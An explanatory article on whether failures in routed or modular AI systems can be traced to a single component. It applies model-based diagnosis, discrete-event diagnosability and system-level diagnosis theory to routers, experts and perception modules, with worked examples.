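# Can failures in modular AI systems be localized to a component?

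## What it means to trace a failure to a component

A modular AI system divides its work among components, each with its own inputs and outputs. Often one component, the router, only decides which of the others, called submodules, will handle an input. When the system gives a bad result, the people running it want to know what to repair. The router may have sent the input to the wrong submodule, or a submodule may have mishandled an input it should have managed. Engineers asked this kind of question about circuits and industrial plants decades before language models existed, and they worked out fairly exactly when it has an answer.

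The submodules can be whole products. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, offers a "model router". Microsoft describes it as a small trained model that estimates which language model in a pool would give the best result for each prompt and sends the prompt to that model. The pool contains models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Every response includes a field that identifies the model that answered, which is a version of GPT-5 mini in Microsoft's sample response. This field is a route label, meaning a record of which submodule handled an input.

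In a mixture-of-experts language model, the submodules are called experts, and routing happens inside the network, separately for each token (a word or piece of a word) and again in each of many layers. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the router scores every expert by multiplying the token's internal representation by a matrix of learned weights, and only the highest-scoring experts run. DeepSeek-AI's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that activates 49 billion of them for a given token. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026), a paper on training such models, lists that model with 384 experts and a learned router that chooses six of them, which allows about 4.3 trillion possible sets of six for one token in one layer.

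Teams of language-model agents have a looser structure. In the formal model of *Who Broke the System?* (2026), one agent acts at a time, and a scheduler determines which. In many teams, an orchestrator, an agent that plans the task and instructs the others, does the router's job. Each action changes the situation that later agents start from, so an early mistake may only surface much later. The paper therefore looks for both the responsible agent and the earliest step that decided the outcome.

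### Failure and fault

Dependability engineers distinguish failures from faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The useful contrast for tracing problems through a modular system is between a failure, which is an unwanted result of the whole system, and a fault, which is one component departing from what it should do.

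A component fault and a system failure can each occur without the other. A router may send an easy question to the wrong model, which happens to answer it correctly, so nobody notices the router's fault. Avižienis and colleagues also allow that a service can fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Foundry's router, for example, accepts images, but InfoQ (2026) reported in August that they have no influence on which model it picks. A user who attaches a difficult chart and types a short, simple question might therefore get a cheap model and a poor answer, although the router did what its documentation describes. Whether that counts as a router fault depends on whether the router is judged against its documentation or against what the user needed.

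How far a failure must be traced also depends on how finely the system is divided. Under the 2004 definitions, every component is itself a system of components, and the division stops where further structure can't be seen or isn't of interest. Each DeepSeek model in Foundry's pool counts as a single submodule there, although it is a mixture of experts with its own routers. An engineer at Microsoft could reasonably stop at "the DeepSeek model was at fault", but an engineer at DeepSeek would have to look inside the model.

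### Diagnosis from a description of the system

Most later work builds on a theory published in 1987 in two papers in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*: Reiter (1987), *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, and de Kleer and Williams (1987), *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*. The approach is now called model-based diagnosis. One describes how the system behaves when every component works, compares this with what happened, and determines which components can no longer be assumed to work if the contradiction is to be removed. This requires only a description of the design and an observation, with no history of past breakdowns. Reiter contrasted it with diagnosis by experience, which relies on rules of thumb about what usually breaks.

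Reiter's formal version has these ingredients:

- SD, the system description, a set of logical sentences.
- COMPONENTS, a finite list of the parts that might be faulty.
- OBS, the observations, also written as logical sentences.
- AB, a predicate meaning "abnormal", so that AB(c) states that component c is faulty and ¬AB(c) that it is working.

A typical sentence in a circuit description is "if x is an adder and x is not abnormal, then the output of x is the sum of its inputs." This does not specify what a broken adder does. In *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA*, Hipler, Leucker and Rodler (2026) call a description that specifies only normal behaviour a weak-fault model.

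A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working. Formally, C is a conflict set if SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∈ C} is inconsistent. A diagnosis is a set of components whose being faulty, with all the others working, would be consistent with the description and the observations. A minimal diagnosis is one from which no component can be removed. (Reiter keeps the word "diagnosis" for the minimal ones, and de Kleer and Williams say "candidate".)

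A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. Diagnoses must be hitting sets because every conflict set contains at least one faulty component. An explanation that included no component from some conflict set would imply that all of that set's components work, which the observations rule out.

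A small circuit that de Kleer and Williams analyze shows why this is useful. It has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders. Adder A1 sums the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 sums the outputs of M2 and M3. For the chosen inputs each multiplier should give 6, so both adders should give 12. The measured outputs are 10 at A1 and 12 at A2.

The wrong output gives the conflict set {A1, M1, M2}. Less obviously, the correct output gives one too. If M1 and A1 are working, M1 sent 6, so M2 must have sent 4 to make the total 10. If M3 and A2 are also working, A2 should show 10, but it shows 12. So {A1, A2, M1, M3} is the second conflict set. The minimal hitting sets of these two conflict sets are {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. M2 is not a diagnosis by itself because it feeds both adders, and a fault there would also have made the second output wrong unless another fault cancelled it.

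Another measurement can narrow down the four remaining explanations. M1's output will be 4 if M1 is the only broken part and 6 if A1 is, so measuring it separates the two single-component explanations. De Kleer and Williams start with a prior probability of failure for each component, then choose each measurement by computing which one would, on average, leave the least uncertainty about the true explanation.

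More evidence does not always shorten the list. If someone probes M2 and reads 5, none of the four diagnoses fits. Reiter shows that four new ones replace them, each involving three components. He also proved that when every current diagnosis predicts a result for a measurement, taking that measurement can rule out single-component diagnoses, but any new diagnosis will involve several components.

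### A router and two experts

The following example is derived from the definitions in the two 1987 papers, neither of which deals with routers in AI systems. It uses about the smallest routed system possible, with a router R and two experts, A and B. The system description has three parts.

1. If R is normal, each query goes to the expert whose domain it belongs to.
2. If A is normal, A answers correctly every query from A's domain that reaches it, and likewise for B with B's domain.
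3. Each query goes to exactly one expert, and that expert's answer is the system's answer.

The description leaves open how A handles queries from B's domain, and how B handles queries from A's.

Now suppose the system gives a wrong answer to a query from A's domain, and the log does not include the route. If R and A were both normal, R would have sent the query to A and A would have answered it correctly. This contradicts the observation, so {R, A} is a conflict set. It is also minimal, because a wrong answer is still possible if only one of them is assumed normal. A may have failed on a query that R routed correctly, or R may have sent the query to B. B appears in no minimal conflict set, since a wrong answer from B to one of A's queries breaks no rule in the description. The minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of {R, A}, which are {R} and {A}. Either the router misdirected the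 query or the expert failed on it, and the log is not enough to tell which.

Adding the route label removes the ambiguity. If the query went to A, assuming that A works normally is enough to produce the contradiction, so the minimal conflict set shrinks to {A} and only the diagnosis {A} remains. If the query went to B, assuming that R works normally is enough to produce the contradiction, so only {R} remains.

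| Observation, for a query from A's domain | Minimal conflict set | Minimal diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, route hidden | {R, A} | {R} and {A} |
| Wrong answer, query went to A | {A} | {A} |
| Wrong answer, query went to B | {R} | {R} |
| Right answer, query went to B | {R} | {R} |
| Right answer, route hidden | none | the empty set |

The last two rows show a case where the router wrongly sent B a question, but B answered it well. The label makes the router's error clear even though the system did not fail. Without the label, there is no contradiction and no reason to suspect an error.

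Logging more queries from A's domain does not make up for the missing label, because each wrong answer yields the same conflict set, {R, A}. A wrong answer to a query from B's domain helps because it adds the conflict set {R, B}. The minimal diagnoses are then {R}, a faulty router, and {A, B}, two faulty experts. If faults are independent, with a 1% chance of a faulty router and a 5% chance for each expert, the first diagnosis is a little under four times as likely as the second.

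But that inference treats a fault as a lasting condition. Hipler and colleagues distinguish this kind of diagnosis, which suits circuits whose parts last much longer than the period of observation, from temporal diagnosis, in which a component can be faulty at one moment and normal at the next, like a network link that fails intermittently. If faults are temporal, the cause of one wrong answer doesn't constrain the cause of the other. The first could come from R or A and the second from R or B, so all four combinations remain possible. De Kleer and Williams excluded intermittent components from the start. Language models seem closer to the temporal case, since they may miss one query and handle a similar one well.

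A minimal diagnosis does not establish that the other components are reliable. When the log shows that the query reached A, the diagnosis {A} is enough to explain the wrong answer, but {R, A} is also consistent with it, since R handled this query correctly but may be unreliable on others. Choosing the smaller set follows what Reiter calls the principle of parsimony. He prefers single-fault explanations because components normally fail independently, an assumption that is less safe for two experts trained on much the same data.

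### What the example takes for granted

The example stipulated that the query belonged to A's domain, so the right route was known. For real routers, the right route is rarely given. In Foundry's router, the right choice for the same prompt depends on which of three settings is in use. According to Microsoft, Quality mode takes the highest-rated model, Balanced mode takes the cheapest model within about 1% to 2% of the best, and Cost mode widens that band to about 5% to 6%. Choosing a much cheaper model rated 4% below the best is therefore right in Cost mode and a fault in Balanced mode, even though the log entry is the same in both.

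The example also required each expert never to be wrong inside its own domain, a standard no language model meets. Suppose we instead describe a normal A as answering 95% of its queries correctly. A single wrong answer then doesn't contradict the description, even if the query was visibly routed to A. There is no conflict set, and the only minimal diagnosis is the empty one, so logic alone no longer assigns the failure to any component. Assigning it requires either statistics over many queries or a standard for the particular query, such as that any competent model should have answered it correctly. Much of the difficulty in applying the 1987 theory to learned components arises because they can err while working normally, probably more than because of their size.

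The third assumption was that the description is complete and correct. De Kleer and Williams write that in troubleshooting, one presumes the model of the device is right and treats every discrepancy as a malfunctioning part. In forming a scientific theory, one instead treats a discrepancy as a reason to change the model. The first approach is justified for a circuit because a circuit has a design. A learned router comes out of training, so a statement of where it ought to send each query is closer to a hypothesis, and when the router departs from it, the hypothesis may need correcting. The early layers of DeepSeek-V4 are an exception. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that a fixed hash function of the token's identity determines the experts in those layers. A fault in that routing would be a programming error, though correct routing could still assign a token to an expert that handles it poorly.

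A complete list of components matters just as much. Reiter acknowledged that his theory needs a list, fixed in advance, of the components that might fail, and that it therefore cannot diagnose bridge faults. These are accidental connections between wires, so they are not on any list of parts.

Automatic failover can cause a similar misdiagnosis in routed services. Microsoft says that when a model in Foundry's pool has a transient problem, the service redirects the request to the next most appropriate model. In the small example, suppose a query from A's domain gets a wrong answer, and the label shows that B gave it. Under the old description, this meant the router was faulty. But R may have chosen A, and the query may have been redirected to B because A was out of service. Once the description includes failover (and assumes the failover mechanism is reliable), the conflict set is again {R,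 A}, so either R or A could be at fault. To tell which, the log must also record the router's first choice, not just the model that answered.

Finally, some queries belong to neither expert. The example has no rule for them, so a wrong answer produces no conflict. This is a coverage gap, meaning that no available submodule can handle the input. It would be odd to blame R, since no routing choice would have succeeded, or B, since it was never given the necessary skill.

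### Detection, identification and diagnosability

Whether a failure can be traced involves several questions with separate answers. Detection means determining whether there was a fault at all. In the formal theory, this is done by checking whether the observations contradict the assumption that every component is normal. Identification means determining which component had the fault, a step Hipler and colleagues call fault localization. Diagnosability is whether the available observations could ever have been enough to determine this. It is a property of the system together with its instruments and logs, and an engineer can assess it before anything goes wrong.

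Detecting a failure is easy in the circuit, where the expected output can be calculated, but it can be the hardest part for a language model, because someone has to establish that the answer was wrong. The router example skipped this step by including "wrong answer" among the observations, but a service that forwards millions of prompts a day doesn't have that observation for most of them.

The other two questions are easier to think about in terms of tests. *Are Diagnostic Concepts Within the Reach of LLMs?* (Sztyber-Betley, Chanthery et al., 2025), which examines whether language models can do model-based diagnosis, restates the standard definitions. A fault is detectable if at least one possible test involves it. It is isolable from a second fault if some test involves the first fault but not the second. A fault that affects no measurement can be neither detected nor identified.

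These definitions can be applied to the router and its two experts, assuming lasting faults. With the route hidden, there are two tests. One checks whether queries from A's domain get right answers, and it involves R and A. The other checks the same for B's domain, and it involves R and B. A fault in R is isolable from a fault in A because the test on B's domain involves R and not A. A fault in A is not isolable from a fault in R because no test involves A without R. A router that misdirects queries from both domains can therefore be told from a faulty A, since a fault in A alone would not explain wrong answers in B's domain. But a faulty A can't be told from a router that misdirects only A's queries, no matter how many queries are logged.

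Recording the route makes it possible to test R and each expert separately. The test of R compares the label with the query's domain. The test of each expert uses only the queries from its own domain that reached it. With these tests, every fault is isolable from every other, which is a static form of diagnosability. For systems that run over time, the definition must also allow for a delay between a fault and the evidence of it.

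## A heating plant and a request log: when recorded events reveal the fault

A heating valve that sticks open overnight may show no sign of failure until the controller next tries to close it. A theory of diagnosis for running systems must therefore allow for delay and use a history of events instead of a single set of readings. Researchers at the University of Michigan published the standard version in 1995. *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996), which had a co-author from the building-controls company Johnson Controls, applied it to heating plants.

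### A plant described by its events

A discrete-event system is always in one of a list of states and changes state only when an event occurs. The simplest plant in the 1996 paper has a valve, a pump and a controller. The valve can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and the pump can be on, off, failed on or failed off. The controller repeats four commands in order: open the valve, start the pump, stop the pump, close the valve. Sampath and colleagues write a small model of each component and combine the models by a fixed rule. An event that appears in several models, such as the command to open the valve, changes the state of all those components at once, while an event that appears in only one, such as the valve getting stuck, changes only that component's state.

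Some events are observable, meaning they are recorded. In the plant, these are the controller's commands and any change in a sensor reading. Faults are treated as unobservable, because a fault that was recorded directly would need no diagnosis. One sensor detects pressure at the pump and another detects flow at the valve. There is flow only when the pump is running and the valve is open.

The projection, written P, turns a full history into its record by deleting every unobservable event. If the valve sticks closed between the command to open it and the command to start the pump, the record contains both commands and a reading of pressure without flow, but not the sticking itself. An engineer can infer the fault from the missing flow.

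A valve that sticks open in this plant, however, can't be detected from the record, even if the pump never fails. The controller always stops the pump before it closes the valve, so the flow has already ended by the time a working valve would close. The readings are therefore the same in every cycle whether the valve works or is stuck open. If the controller signaled the valve to close while the pump was still running, continued flow would reveal the fault.

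### The 1995 definition

Let L be the set of all event sequences that the system can produce, with and without faults. The engineer sorts the faults into types F₁, F₂ and so on. One type can pool several faults if it doesn't matter which of them occurred. L is diagnosable if

A system is diagnosable if its recorded events are always enough to identify the type of a fault within a bounded number of events after it occurs. Each fault type has its own bound, which counts unrecorded events as well as recorded ones. Once that many events have followed a fault, every possible run of the system that would produce the same record also contains a fault of that type.

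Here Ψ(Fᵢ) is the set of histories that end in a fault of type i, L/s is the set of possible continuations of s, and |t| is the number of events in t.

The condition requires that once a fault has occurred and the system has run for at least nᵢ more events, every history that would have left the same record also contains a fault of that type. The number nᵢ may differ between fault types but not between histories, so it is a guaranteed maximum delay in detecting the fault. The stuck-open valve violates the condition because, however many events follow the fault, some history with a working valve leaves an identical record.

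The definition assumes that the system never halts, because it could then stop before the evidence arrived. It also assumes that the system has no endless loop of unobservable events, because it could then run forever without adding anything to the record. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) later extended the definition to systems that can halt.

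### The diagnoser

To check the condition, the Michigan group builds a second machine, the diagnoser, from the model of the plant. After each recorded event, the diagnoser's state is a list of every state the plant could be in, whereas the 1987 theory lists minimal sets of faulty components. Each entry is labeled with the fault types that would have occurred on the way to that state. If every entry carries the label Fᵢ, a fault of type i has certainly occurred. If only some entries carry it, the fault may or may not have occurred.

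In the small plant with a reliable pump, after the first command to open the valve, the valve may be working, stuck open, or stuck closed. If the sensor reads flow once the pump starts, the valve is not stuck closed. Stopping the pump ends the flow whether the valve works or is stuck open, and closing the valve then changes no reading, so the cycle begins again with both possibilities remaining.

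A loop of uncertain states in the diagnoser makes a system undiagnosable only if the plant has two matching loops, one that it can keep following after the fault and one that it can keep following without the fault. The Michigan group calls a diagnoser loop that meets this condition an indeterminate cycle. Their main theorem is that a system is diagnosable exactly when its diagnoser has no indeterminate cycle for any fault type.

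### Faults that hide other faults

The 1996 paper also analyzes a larger plant with a boiler, a fan and a heating load that comes and goes. In one version the valve and the controller can fail, and the only sensor measures flow. A controller that has "failed on" behaves as though there were always demand for heat. If the record shows a command to open the valve after demand has gone, the controller must have failed on. The inference works because the record contains both the demand and the command, so an engineer can compare what the controller did with what it should have done.

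If the pump then starts and there is still no flow, the valve must be stuck closed as well. If there is flow, the valve may be working or stuck open, and the record will never show which. Only a command to close the valve could distinguish the two cases, and a controller that is stuck on never sends one.

To avoid rejecting a plant for this reason, Sampath and colleagues use a weaker property called I-diagnosability. It pairs each fault with an indicator event and requires a diagnosis only if that event follows the fault. The indicator for a stuck-open valve is the command to close it. The plant meets this weaker requirement.

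Another version of the plant fails even the weaker test. Here the pump and the valve can fail, and the sensors measure pump pressure and valve flow. Once the pump has failed off, there is no flow whatever the valve does, so commanding the valve to open or close can't show whether it has failed. Replacing the flow sensor with one that reads the position of the valve's stem makes the plant I-diagnosable without adding a sensor. The new sensor helps because its reading depends only on the valve, while flow also depends on the pump.

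### A test with two copies

Each state of a diagnoser is a set of possibilities, so in the worst case the diagnoser's size grows exponentially with the size of the plant model. *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2001) gives a test whose running time grows only polynomially. *Polynomial-time verification of diagnosability of partially observed discrete-event systems* (Yoo and Lafortune, 2002) gives further polynomial algorithms, which also cover I-diagnosability and use a machine called a verifier. Such tests work because two histories are enough to violate the definition of diagnosability if one contains the fault, the other does not, and both produce the same record. For each fault type, the procedure is roughly as follows.

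1. Take two copies of the system model, and give each a flag that is set once the fault has occurred.
2. Let each copy take unobservable events independently, but make both take every observable event together. Their records are then always identical.
3. Look for a reachable loop in which the first copy's flag is set and the second copy's is not.

If there is such a loop, the copies can go around it any number of times, so no delay is long enough. Each lap adds at least one event to the record, because the definition assumes there are no loops made only of unobservable events. If there is no such loop, the delay is limited because the number of pairs is finite.

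A model with N states has at most 2N flagged states and so at most 4N² pairs. The model of the heating plant with the failing controller has 104 states, which gives at most 43,264 pairs but 2²⁰⁸, or about 4 × 10⁶², possible sets of flagged states. The diagnoser for that plant had only 158 states, and Sampath and colleagues report that, in their limited experience, real systems rarely come near the worst case. A running diagnoser also needs to store only its current state, because it can compute the next one when an event arrives. The two-copy test matters most at the design stage, when an engineer is deciding what to record.

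### The request log

None of these papers deals with routers in AI systems. The derivation below applies their definitions to the router R and the experts A and B from the earlier example. *A Discrete Event Systems Approach to Network Fault Management*, by Bhattacharyya, Huang and colleagues, is a closer precedent than the heating plant. It uses the same framework to detect and locate faults in communication network protocols.

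Each query belongs to A's domain or B's. When a query arrives, R sends it to an expert, the expert replies, and a reviewer grades the reply good or bad. Three lasting faults are possible: R starts sending A's queries to B, A starts answering its own queries badly, or B starts answering its own queries badly. For simplicity, assume that a working expert always answers queries from its own domain well and that B always answers A's queries badly.

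Suppose the log records only arrivals and grades. When the router is faulty, each query from A's domain produces "query, dispatch to B, bad reply". When A is faulty, each produces "query, dispatch to A, bad reply". The projection deletes the dispatches, so both histories leave "query, bad reply", repeated for as long as the queries keep coming. In the two-copy test, the copy with a faulty router and the copy with a faulty A take each arrival and grade together and the dispatches separately. They return to the same pair of states after every query, which is the loop, so this log cannot separate the two faults, however long it runs. B's fault leaves the same record if the queries come from B's domain.

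The same log is enough if the operator only wants to detect that something is broken. With the three faults grouped into one type, the operator can detect a fault from the first bad reply.

Adding fields to the log separates the faults step by step:

| Recorded in addition to arrivals and grades | Faults that can leave the same record indefinitely |
|---|---|
| Nothing | R, A and B |
| The query's domain | R and A |
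| The route label | R and B |
| The query's domain and the route label | None, if the relevant queries keep arriving |

If the log records only the route label, a long run of bad replies from B may mean that B is failing on its own queries or that R is sending it A's. Some of these logs would happen to reveal which component is faulty. For example, a bad reply from B followed by a good one rules out a lasting fault in B, so R must be at fault. But diagnosability requires every sufficiently long log to reveal the faulty component. If the log also records the query's domain, a query from A's domain that goes to B shows that R is faulty before B replies, much as an "open valve" command when there was no demand showed that the heating controller was faulty.

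The last row needs its condition because a broken expert produces no evidence while it receives no queries. After A breaks, all the later queries might belong to B's domain, so even the full log fails the strict 1995 definition. I-diagnosability fits better if the indicator events are well chosen. For a fault in A, the indicator should be the dispatch to A of a query from A's domain. The arrival of such a query is not enough, because if R is also broken, the query goes to B and A's state stays hidden, like that of the valve behind the dead pump.

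Logs from agent teams often resemble the third row. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications and asked language models to diagnose the resulting traces. When the injected fault sent a task to the wrong agent, the trace showed which agent received the task but not which one should have. Four open models with up to 14 billion parameters each had this fault in their top three guesses for at most 3 of 25 traces. DeepSeek-v4-pro, a much stronger model, did so for 10 of 25.

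Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though. DeepSeek-v4-pro recognized a looping tool call in only 2 of 25 traces, although the repeats were plainly visible. Even when a log is guaranteed to contain enough evidence, a particular diagnoser may not use it.

### When each component keeps its own log

The theory so far assumes one observer with one record. Decentralized diagnosis has several sites, each with its own projection. If the sites can't communicate, the usual requirement is that at least one site's record alone is enough to establish the fault after a bounded delay.

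In the example, suppose R's log holds each query's domain and route, while each expert's log holds the queries it received, without their domains, and the grades of its replies. R's log is enough to reveal a fault in R. A's log is enough to reveal a fault in A, since under the stated assumptions A never receives a query from B's domain. Neither log alone is enough to reveal a fault in B. B's log shows bad replies, but these might be answers to misrouted queries. R's log shows which queries were misrouted but not how the replies were graded.

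Someone who combined the two logs could identify the fault. Under the example's assumptions, counting is enough, because B must be at fault if it has more bad grades than misrouted queries from R. Counting would not be enough if B sometimes answered A's queries well. If B then handled one of its own queries and one misrouted query at the same time and got one bad grade, no one could tell from the separate logs which query received it. Attaching a request identifier to each query and recording it in both logs solves this.

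Modular diagnosability addresses a different problem, the size of the combined model. A nitric acid cooling system in the 1996 paper has only six small component models, but combining them gives 368 states, and adding the sensor readings brings the total to 646. If each of the 384 experts in a layer of DeepSeek-V4 could be either sound or faulty, there would be 2³⁸⁴ combinations, even without modelling the queries. A modular analysis uses the separate component models to identify conditions under which a local diagnoser for each component is enough. In a routed system, an expert's local diagnoser needs the domain of each query the expert receives, because otherwise it can't distinguish the expert's mistakes from the router's.

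### When the diagnoser can act

An engineer who can influence the system may be able to create the missing evidence. The older approach is to send test commands and watch the response. In 1998, Sampath and colleagues proposed active diagnosis, which means designing the controller so that the system is diagnosable in ordinary operation. They start with a set of acceptable histories and look for the largest diagnosable subset that a controller can enforce, given which events it can observe and which it can block. Their procedure always finishes in a finite number of steps. They note that two controllers can meet every other design goal equally well while only one makes the system diagnosable. In the small plant, the order in which the controller closes the valve and stops the pump seems minor, but it determines whether the system is diagnosable.

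Both approaches carry over to the request log (again by derivation). Test queries with a known domain and a known answer make up for a missing domain field, but not for a missing route label. A bad reply to a test query from A's domain could still be due to R or to A, because the query passed through both. If the operator can bypass the router and send the query directly to A, the result depends on A alone, just as the stem sensor's reading depends on the valve alone. To apply the controller-design approach, a routing service could guarantee that every expert receives a query from its own domain at least once in every thousand queries. With the full log and a sound router, that would put an upper limit on the wait for evidence.

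Restricting a system's behavior can also remove the evidence needed to diagnose it. Sampath and colleagues note that a restricted version of a diagnosable system may not be diagnosable. One reason is that it may stop before the event that would reveal the fault. Similarly, a service that withdraws an expert after its first bad reply protects users from that expert, but loses later replies that might have shown whether the expert was at fault.

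Engineers are still extending this part of the theory. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) combines the modular and active problems and adds prognosis, which means predicting a fault before it happens.

### When behaviour is random

Under the 1995 definition, a one-in-a-billion history counts as much as a typical one. If the events have known probabilities, we can reasonably require only that the chance of the fault remaining undiagnosed falls towards zero as the log grows. The possibility that A never receives any work is then no longer a problem. If each query independently has a 10% chance of belonging to A's domain, the chance that 50 queries all miss A is about 0.5%, and it keeps shrinking with more queries.

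A weaker requirement is that the probability of the fault, given the log, approaches one, without the log having to establish the fault with logical certainty. Learned components generally need this version because they can err while working normally.

Known error rates can sometimes make up for a missing route label. Suppose the operator knows that either A or R is faulty, that a faulty A answers 90% of its queries badly, and that B answers 60% of A's queries badly when R sends them there. After 100 queries from A's domain, the operator could blame A if at least 75 replies were bad and R otherwise. If errors are independent, this rule would be wrong less than 1% of the time under either fault. If both rates were 60%, however, the two faults would produce logs with the same statistics, and more queries would not help. The operator must also know the rates in advance, and they must stay the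 same, which is hard to guarantee when a provider can update a model at any time.

### What learned components strain

Sampath and colleagues say their theory suits faults that cause "a distinct change in the system status" but don't necessarily stop the system. A stuck valve is a good example, because valves stick in a few known ways and then stay stuck. The model must include every fault as an event, along with how the system behaves afterwards. Nobody has a comparable list of faults for a language model, whose mistakes can take as many forms as its answers.

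Faults that come and go with the input may be the harder problem. In the diagnoser, a fault label stays attached once it has appeared, so the theory determines whether a fault has ever occurred. For a valve, that is nearly the same as whether it needs repair now. But every expert in a language model will soon have failed at least once, so knowing that A has failed gives the operator little guidance about what to fix.

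One could adapt the theory by treating a persistent weakness as the fault, such as "A mishandles questions about Portuguese tax law". The indicator event is then the arrival of such a question at A. The fault is again a lasting condition that the log can reveal, but only if somebody thought to put that weakness in the model.

Little of the 2025 and 2026 research on language-model agents applies the discrete-event theory. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a suitable kind of model, treating a tool-using agent as a finite-state machine and recording the state, action, next state and change in memory at each step. But it uses the model for recovery, to establish when a system can safely roll back one failed subtask without repeating the whole job. For instance, if a scheduling agent has already sent invitations based on an outdated calendar, redoing only the calendar search could leave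 invitations for a time that is no longer available. The method starts from failures that produce an explicit signal, such as a timeout or an error message, and excludes silent failures and the search for root causes. It therefore does not address the central problem of the 1995 theory, which is how to infer unobservable faults.

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) draws on model-based diagnosis and the monitoring of partially observed programs, and reaches almost the same condition as the bracketed part of the 1995 definition. Han considers rules for how a team of agents shares information, such as a rule that certain information must reach a certain agent. The records show that a run broke a rule only if every complete run consistent with them broke it. If no consistent run broke the rule, the records show there was no violation. Otherwise, the verdict is "unknown". Han proves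 that removing records can turn a definite verdict into "unknown" but can never reverse it. The discrete-event theory has the same property, since deleting more events from the record can only add to the histories that fit it.

Language models don't follow this logic unless the prompt states it. Han gave a model sets of records with decisive items missing, so that "unknown" was the only justified verdict. With a generic prompt, the model gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases. When the prompt stated the rules of evidence, the model gave a definite verdict in 53 of the 533 cases where it produced a valid answer.

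Han's method evaluates one finished run at a time. It has no counterpart to nᵢ, the guaranteed maximum delay, so it can't assure a team in advance that its logs will be good enough. But it doesn't need a list of the ways a language model can malfunction, because it defines a violation by the rule that the run broke. An agent's own reasoning errors therefore fall outside the method unless they also break a rule. This limits its use in deciding whether a router or an expert is at fault, because it can establish that required information never reached an agent, but not that an agent answered badly despite having everything it needed.

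## Perception modules in a self-driving car: how many faults cross-checks can identify

A diagnoser for a heating plant needs a model of how the valves and pumps behave. Nobody can write an equivalent model for a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, because nobody can list the right output for every image. But a self-driving car usually has several modules observing the same scene, so an engineer can compare their outputs. If the camera module reports three obstacles ahead and the lidar module, which uses laser distance measurements, reports four, at least one is wrong. In two papers, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) work out how many faults such cross-checks can identify, building on a 1960s theory about computers with many processors.

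### Units that test each other

In 1967, Preparata, Metze and Chien published a model of a system whose units test one another. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) summarizes its assumptions. A healthy unit always reports correctly whether the unit it tests is faulty, while a faulty unit's reports may be right or wrong. Someone outside the system uses the full list of test results, called the syndrome, to determine which units are faulty.

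A system is t-diagnosable if every possible syndrome is enough to identify all the faulty units, provided that there are at most t of them. (Event-based diagnosability limits the delay in identifying a fault, not the number of faults.) Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, restate a theorem that gives the exact conditions. Let n be the number of units. For any set X of units, let Γ(X) be the units outside X that at least one member of X tests. The system is t-diagnosable if and only if

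1. n ≥ 2t + 1;
2. at least t other units test each unit;
3. for every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, and every set X of n − 2t + p units, Γ(X) has more than p members.

The first condition requires most units to be fault-free. If there were only 2t units, the units in each half could pass one another and fail every unit in the other half. Either half could then be the faulty one.

The second condition is necessary because, without it, a unit's testers could all be faulty. Suppose fewer than t units test a unit U, and all of them are faulty. They may report the same results whether or not U is faulty, and so may U. There are at most t faults in either case, so we can't tell from the syndrome whether U is faulty.

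To see why the third condition is needed, suppose a set X of the stated size tests exactly p units outside it. No member of X tests the other 2t − 2p units outside X, which we can divide into two equal groups. The faulty units might be the p tested units and the first group, or the p tested units and the second group. Each explanation involves t faults. All of X is healthy in both, so its reports are the same, and the faulty units can report whatever makes the rest of the syndrome match.

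A standard example has five units in a ring, where each unit tests the next and unit 5 tests unit 1. Suppose only unit 1 is faulty. Unit 5 fails unit 1, units 2, 3 and 4 pass the units they test, and unit 1 may pass or fail unit 2. If unit 1 passes unit 2, the only failed test is unit 5's test of unit 1, so at least one of those two units is faulty. But unit 4 passed unit 5, so if unit 5 were faulty, unit 4 would have to be faulty too. With at most one fault, it must be in unit 1. If unit 1 instead fails unit 2, unit 1 is the only unit involved in both failed tests.

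When two faults are possible, the first of these syndromes becomes ambiguous. Unit 1 may be the only faulty unit, or unit 2 may be faulty too, because a faulty unit 1 can pass a faulty unit 2. Five units can be enough to identify two faults, but only if each unit has at least two testers, and in the ring each has only one. Even knowing that there are exactly two faults would not always identify them. If units 1 and 3 fail their tests, the faulty pair could be units 1 and 2 or units 1 and 3.

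*Diagnosabilities of regular networks* describes a weaker guarantee, which narrows the faults to a small set of suspects instead of identifying them exactly. If there are at most two faults and the only failed test in the ring is the one on unit 1, the suspects are units 1 and 2, and a technician could replace both.

### Estimating a car's position

The 2020 paper applies the theorem to eleven modules that use data from GPS, lidar, cameras, motion sensors and a detailed map to estimate where a car is. The modules do different jobs, so their tests take different forms. The module that estimates motion from camera images can report that an image is too dark to use. A map module can reject a GPS position that is in water on the map. The final module, which combines the estimates, can report that one of them does not fit the others.

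With eleven modules, the first condition allows up to five faults. The second lowers the limit to two because some modules have only two testers. The third lowers it to one because of the two modules that estimate the car's absolute position, one from GPS and one by matching lidar scans to the map. These two modules test each other, and the only other module that tests them is the fusion module. If the fusion module and one of the position modules are both faulty, the fusion module's reports can't be trusted, and the only other evidence is the position modules' tests of each other.

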